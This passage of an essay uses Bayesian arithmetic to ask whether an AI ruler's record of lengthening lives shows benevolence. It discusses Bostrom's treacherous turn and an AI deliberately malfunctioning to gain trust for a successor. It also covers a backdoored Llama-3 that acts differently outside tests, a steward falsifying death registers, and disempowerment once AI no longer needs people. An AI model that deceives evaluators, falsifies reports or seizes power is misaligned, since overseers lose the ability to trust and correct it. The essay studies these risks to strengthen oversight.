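| Benevolent and able | 40% | 0.9 | 55% | 12% |
| Able but not benevolent | 40% | 0.7 | 42% | 35% |
| Not able | 20% | 0.1 | 3% | 53% |

Large gains mainly show that the steward is able. The chance that it is able, whether or not it is benevolent, rises from 80% to 97%. The chance that it is benevolent rises by only 15 percentage points, and most of that rise comes from ruling out incompetence. Proof of ability alone would have raised the chance of benevolence to 50% (0.4 ÷ 0.8).

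A fall in survival is much stronger evidence than a large gain. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Large gains are 1.29 times as probable under a benevolent and able steward as under an able one that is not benevolent (0.9 ÷ 0.7). A fall is three times as probable under the steward that is not benevolent (0.3 ÷ 0.1). Good figures can't change beliefs much because people expect them from any able steward.

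### Changing the inputs

All these inputs are illustrative. No AI has ruled, so nobody can measure how often AI rulers lengthen lives. The table shows how much the answer changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Benevolent and able, after large gains | Benevolent and able, after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 12% |
| Able stewards that are not benevolent deliver gains with probability 0.2 | 78% | 7% |
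| They deliver gains with probability 0.9 | 49% | 15% |
| People start at 10% for benevolent and able, 70% for able but not benevolent | 15% | 2.5% |
| People start at 70% for benevolent and able, 10% for able but not benevolent | 88% | 25% |
| New medicines help everywhere, so the chances of gains are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 | 44% | 14% |

Survival gains are a strong reason to trust a ruler only if able rulers who aren't benevolent rarely deliver them. Cuba and Rwanda give reason to doubt this for human rulers, and there is even more reason to doubt it for an AI that could run hospitals superbly for its own purposes.

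The starting belief matters just as much. After the same large gains, a sceptic who began at 10% is at 15%, while an optimist who began at 70% is at 88%. Neither has made a mistake, so survival figures will not settle their disagreement. They would have to argue about the reasons for their starting beliefs, such as how developers trained the steward and what inspectors found inside it.

If cures are spreading everywhere, as AI developers promise, large gains in survival barely change the 40% probability that a steward is both benevolent and able. A fall in survival is also weak evidence when bad luck would probably cause it under any steward. If a pandemic would reduce survival with a probability of 0.8 under a benevolent and able steward, 0.85 under an able one that is not benevolent and 0.95 under one that is not able, a fall lowers the 40% only to 38%. Overseers should therefore compare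 a steward's record with those of similar countries in the same years.

### Why twenty good years are not twenty pieces of evidence

Suppose a good year is 1.29 times as probable under a benevolent steward as under one that is not benevolent (0.9 ÷ 0.7). If each year were independent evidence, twenty good years would be about 150 times as probable under the benevolent steward. Starting from even odds, that would put the chance of benevolence above 99%.

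The expert in the Clark case made the same error. He reached 1 in 73 million by squaring the chance of a single cot death, which is valid only if two deaths in one family are independent. The Royal Statistical Society saw strong reasons to think they are not, since a family may carry an unknown genetic or environmental risk. The mathematics magazine Plus put the chance of a first cot death at 1 in 1,303 and the chance of a second in the same family at roughly 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 130,000, more than 500 times the probability given in court. With 650,000 births a year in England and Wales, about five families a year would have two cot deaths.

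A steward's good years also share causes, such as its abilities, the hospitals it inherited and its reasons for keeping people alive. Suppose that three quarters of able stewards without benevolence need people's approval, so they deliver gains in 90% of years, as benevolent ones do. The other quarter need nothing from anyone and deliver gains in 10% of years. Able stewards without benevolence still deliver gains in 70% of years on average (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

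One good year raises the chance of benevolence from 40% to 55%. A second raises it to 57%, because it nearly eliminates the stewards that need nothing. The next eighteen good years together add less than half a percentage point, because by then only benevolent and approval-seeking stewards are left, and they produce identical records. The likelihood ratio for the whole twenty years is 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33, not 150.

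A long record of good survival figures rules out incompetent and impatient rulers. It also lets overseers see how the AI behaves when conditions change, and a year in which it gave up something it wanted in order to keep the hospitals open would be stronger evidence than ten easy years. But length alone adds little, and even twenty good years are weak evidence that there is no hidden risk of catastrophe.

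### A ruler that needs approval

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which a good safety record misleads people. Driverless vehicles crash less as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves better the smarter it gets. They release it, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak because it has to, then acts on its own values without warning once it is strong enough.

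An AI can turn harmful without having planned to. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this best by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Similarly, an AI steward told to lengthen lives could build clinics for twenty years, without any pretence, because that was the best method it had, and then start confining people once it was able to.

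Even a fault that engineers find and repair may not be reassuring. Bostrom suggests that an AI might malfunction on purpose and accept being shut down if that led engineers to trust a successor with similar goals. This is a thought experiment, with no estimate of how likely this is. It shows that we should expect a weak AI to behave well whether or not it is benevolent.

In *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers deliberately modified Llama-3, a language model from Meta, to follow a different policy whenever the signs of a test were missing. Standard tests could not distinguish it from a well-behaved model. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot separate an AI that shares our aims from one that complies only under certain conditions. Tests can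 also make a model look worse than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some bad behaviour in tests to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give people what they seem to be looking for.

A laboratory can try to hide a test from a model, but a steward that people can dismiss knows that it is always on trial, so overseers have no unobserved years to compare with the observed ones. In the example above, twenty good years justify a 90% forecast of gains next year. If the steward stops needing approval, and the approval-seekers then behave like those that never needed it, the same record justifies a forecast of only 56% (0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.1).

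Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a human version of this problem, in which people must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives they don't know. Even a selfish partner has a reason to be reliable, because reliability earns trust. In some situations, however, a selfish partner gains more by exploiting that trust.

Suppose that serving people is worth 1 unit a year to a selfish steward, and that it values each year at 95% of the one before. Serving forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 units. If betraying people would bring it 10 units, it keeps serving them. But suppose its good record persuades people to put it in charge of the army and the courts, which raises the reward for betrayal to 30 units. It will now betray them, because betrayal is worth more than serving.

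### A ruler that needs its people

A steward may serve people because it needs them, rather than for approval. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has pushed governments to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. The paper contrasts such governments with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

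If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and runs the security forces, the state no longer depends on its citizens for them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without an AI plotting it, because companies and governments would hand over one task after another as AI became better at each. For a while the state might look "highly efficient and even benevolent", with less crime, less corruption and better services, while citizens' votes mattered less and less. In their more extreme scenario, people eventually struggle to get basic necessities in a rich economy, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Survival figures would worsen at that point, when people could no longer do much about it.

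Every human government on record needed at least some of its people, which gave it a reason to keep them alive. A steward that needed nobody would have less reason, so the probability that an able but non-benevolent one would deliver long lives might be 0.2, instead of the 0.7 we might estimate from human governments. Large gains would then raise the chance of benevolence to 78%. Survival figures are therefore most informative about a steward's motives after it has stopped needing people, which is also when people are least able to act on the figures.

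Overseers could track this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. They suggest measuring the share that goes to AI and the proportion of major decisions that AI systems make. Overseers could also measure the proportion of police and soldiers who are human. As the human share of these falls, the steward's earlier record becomes a poorer guide to what it will do.

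The evidence that rulers neglect people they don't need is mixed. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have lived largely on oil and gas, yet life expectancy in both is about 80 or higher. Their rulers still need loyal families, officials and soldiers, so they are less independent than a steward could be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the steward still needed human engineers or taxpayers, the steward would still have a selfish reason to look after them.

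### What would make survival figures more telling

Survival gains are stronger evidence of benevolence when a steward seeking approval or labour would have had little reason to produce them. An obvious case is gains for people who can offer it neither, such as life prisoners, refugees without papers, people with severe dementia and no family, and people abroad with a disease the steward could cheaply cure. If large gains for such people have a probability of 0.8 under a benevolent and able steward, 0.2 under an able one that is not benevolent, and 0.1 under one that is not able, observing them would raise the probability of benevolence from 40% to 76%.

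This check fails if the steward knows which groups overseers are watching, because it can treat those groups well for show. It also fails if overseers choose the groups after seeing the figures. If they examine 50 groups and each has an independent 5% chance of a misleading result, the chance of at least one is 92%. The Royal Statistical Society criticised a similar double use of data in the Clark case, where the expert's figure applied to families with characteristics chosen to match hers. Overseers could avoid both problems by choosing the groups at the start and keeping the list sealed until they count the deaths.

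Independent measurement matters because a steward that controls the registers can publish good figures whether or not they are true. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the steward is benevolent and able, a 40% chance that it is able but not benevolent, and a 20% chance that it is not able but can falsify the figures. If the probabilities of good published figures in these cases are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the chance of benevolence after seeing such figures is 0.36 ÷ 0.90, or 40%, the same as before.

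When the figures include illness, people could set the weights for it themselves. Paula de Couto, Rupprecht and colleagues (2024), in *Willingness to Live Under Impairment*, studied how willing 790 Germans aged 39 to 90 were to live with an impairment. Middle-aged people were less willing if they feared becoming a burden or thought health especially important. A national average therefore misrepresents many individuals. If each person chose their own weights, an AI ruler could not raise its score by revising an official table or by giving people extra years they considered worthless. It could still influence their answers by making them feel like a burden, so overseers would also have to ask about that fear.

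Respecting people's refusals of treatment may be the most useful sign that an AI ruler can be trusted, because doing so worsens its survival record. If 10 of every 100 people decline treatment that would give them two more years, life expectancy will be 0.2 years lower under a ruler that respects their decision than under one that treats them by force.

Hospitals already show a similar pattern. Pollock, Herrin and colleagues (2020) analysed 4.9 million Medicare hospital stays in *Association of Do-Not-Resuscitate Patient Case Mix With Publicly Reported Risk-Standardized Hospital Mortality*, ranking hospitals by the share of patients who arrived with an order not to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. The published death rate for heart failure was 11.7% in the fifth of hospitals with the most such patients and 10.7% in the fifth with the fewest. Death rates for heart attacks, strokes,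 pneumonia and chronic lung disease were also higher in the first group. The published rates, which affect hospitals' payments and star ratings, adjust for dozens of illnesses but not for these orders. Patients with such orders may also be sicker in ways the records miss, so their refusals may not explain the whole difference.

Pollock and colleagues recommend adjusting the rates for these orders, which would be fairer to hospitals. If a steward's figures were adjusted this way, honouring refusals would no longer lower them, so doing so would reveal less about its motives. The steward could also hide neglect by recording that the neglected patients had refused treatment. Overseers might do better to leave the survival figures unadjusted and have independent witnesses confirm a sample of refusals.

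Suppose the probability that a steward honours refusals even when this lowers its score is 0.9 if it is benevolent and able, 0.4 if it is able but not benevolent, and 0.5 if it is not able. Honoured refusals together with large gains would then raise the chance of benevolence to about 73%, compared with 55% for the gains alone. A slightly lower life expectancy with honoured refusals is therefore better evidence of benevolence than a higher one without them. But overseers shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios for several signs as if they were independent, because an approval-seeking steward that knew about all the tests could decide to pass every one.

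### Whether people can judge for themselves

Defenders of survival figures can answer much of the criticism well by arguing that people want long lives more than almost anything else, that they can tell whether they are getting them, and that outsiders who explain away their satisfaction are being condescending.

Surveys partly support this. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Donner, Fortney and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans whether they would like to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. If they could keep their physical and mental health, 797 chose 120 or more, and about 42% of the whole sample chose an unlimited life. If they could keep only one of the two, 65.3% chose 85. Nobody could choose less than 85, and the respondents came from an online panel. In a second survey of 1,500 people, 74.4% wanted to reach 120 if their health was guaranteed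 and 57.4% if it wasn't.

People want much shorter lives when they can name any age and the question doesn't mention health. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Are Thinking About Aging* (2025), a survey of 8,750 adults, the average American wanted to live to 91, compared with a life expectancy of 78. Its full results show that only 5% chose 121 or older. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that Americans are more interested in growing old gracefully than in reversing ageing. Among 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, cited in *To Live or Die*, 25.8% wanted to reach 100 and 21.2% did not want to reach 80.

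Some people want shorter lives than they are likely to have. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 internet survey in which 1,500 Japanese people wanted to live to 77.1 on average, when life expectancy was 81.1 for men and 87.3 for women. Those who wanted shorter lives tended to worry about money, illness, dependence and isolation. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness and isolation*, found that Germans aged 43 and over wanted to live to 90 on average. The desired age was about a year and a half lower for each extra point on a four-point loneliness scale, even after adjusting for health. The effect is small and the survey can't show what causes it. Still, these findings suggest that people want a long life if it comes with health and company. If a steward raised life expectancy to 95 while the age people hoped to reach fell to 80, overseers should ask why.

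The claim that people can judge for themselves is stronger. They know better than any index whether their past twenty years have been good. But that doesn't tell them what the steward will do when it no longer needs their approval, just as customers can't tell from good service whether a bank is solvent. Their judgment also protects them only if they can act on it. Elected politicians need approval too, and many serve voters well for that reason. A steward that isn't benevolent can likewise rule well as long as people can remove it.

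How much trust people need therefore depends on what they would give up. Suppose that extending a steward's power brings a gain of 10 if it is benevolent. If it isn't, people lose 5 before dismissing it, or 100 if they no longer can. Extending its power for a few years, with the right to dismiss it, is worthwhile if the chance that it is benevolent is above one third (5 ÷ 15). Giving up that right is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 91% (100 ÷ 110). Since the chance is 57% after twenty good years, people could reasonably renew the steward's term but should not give up the right to end it.
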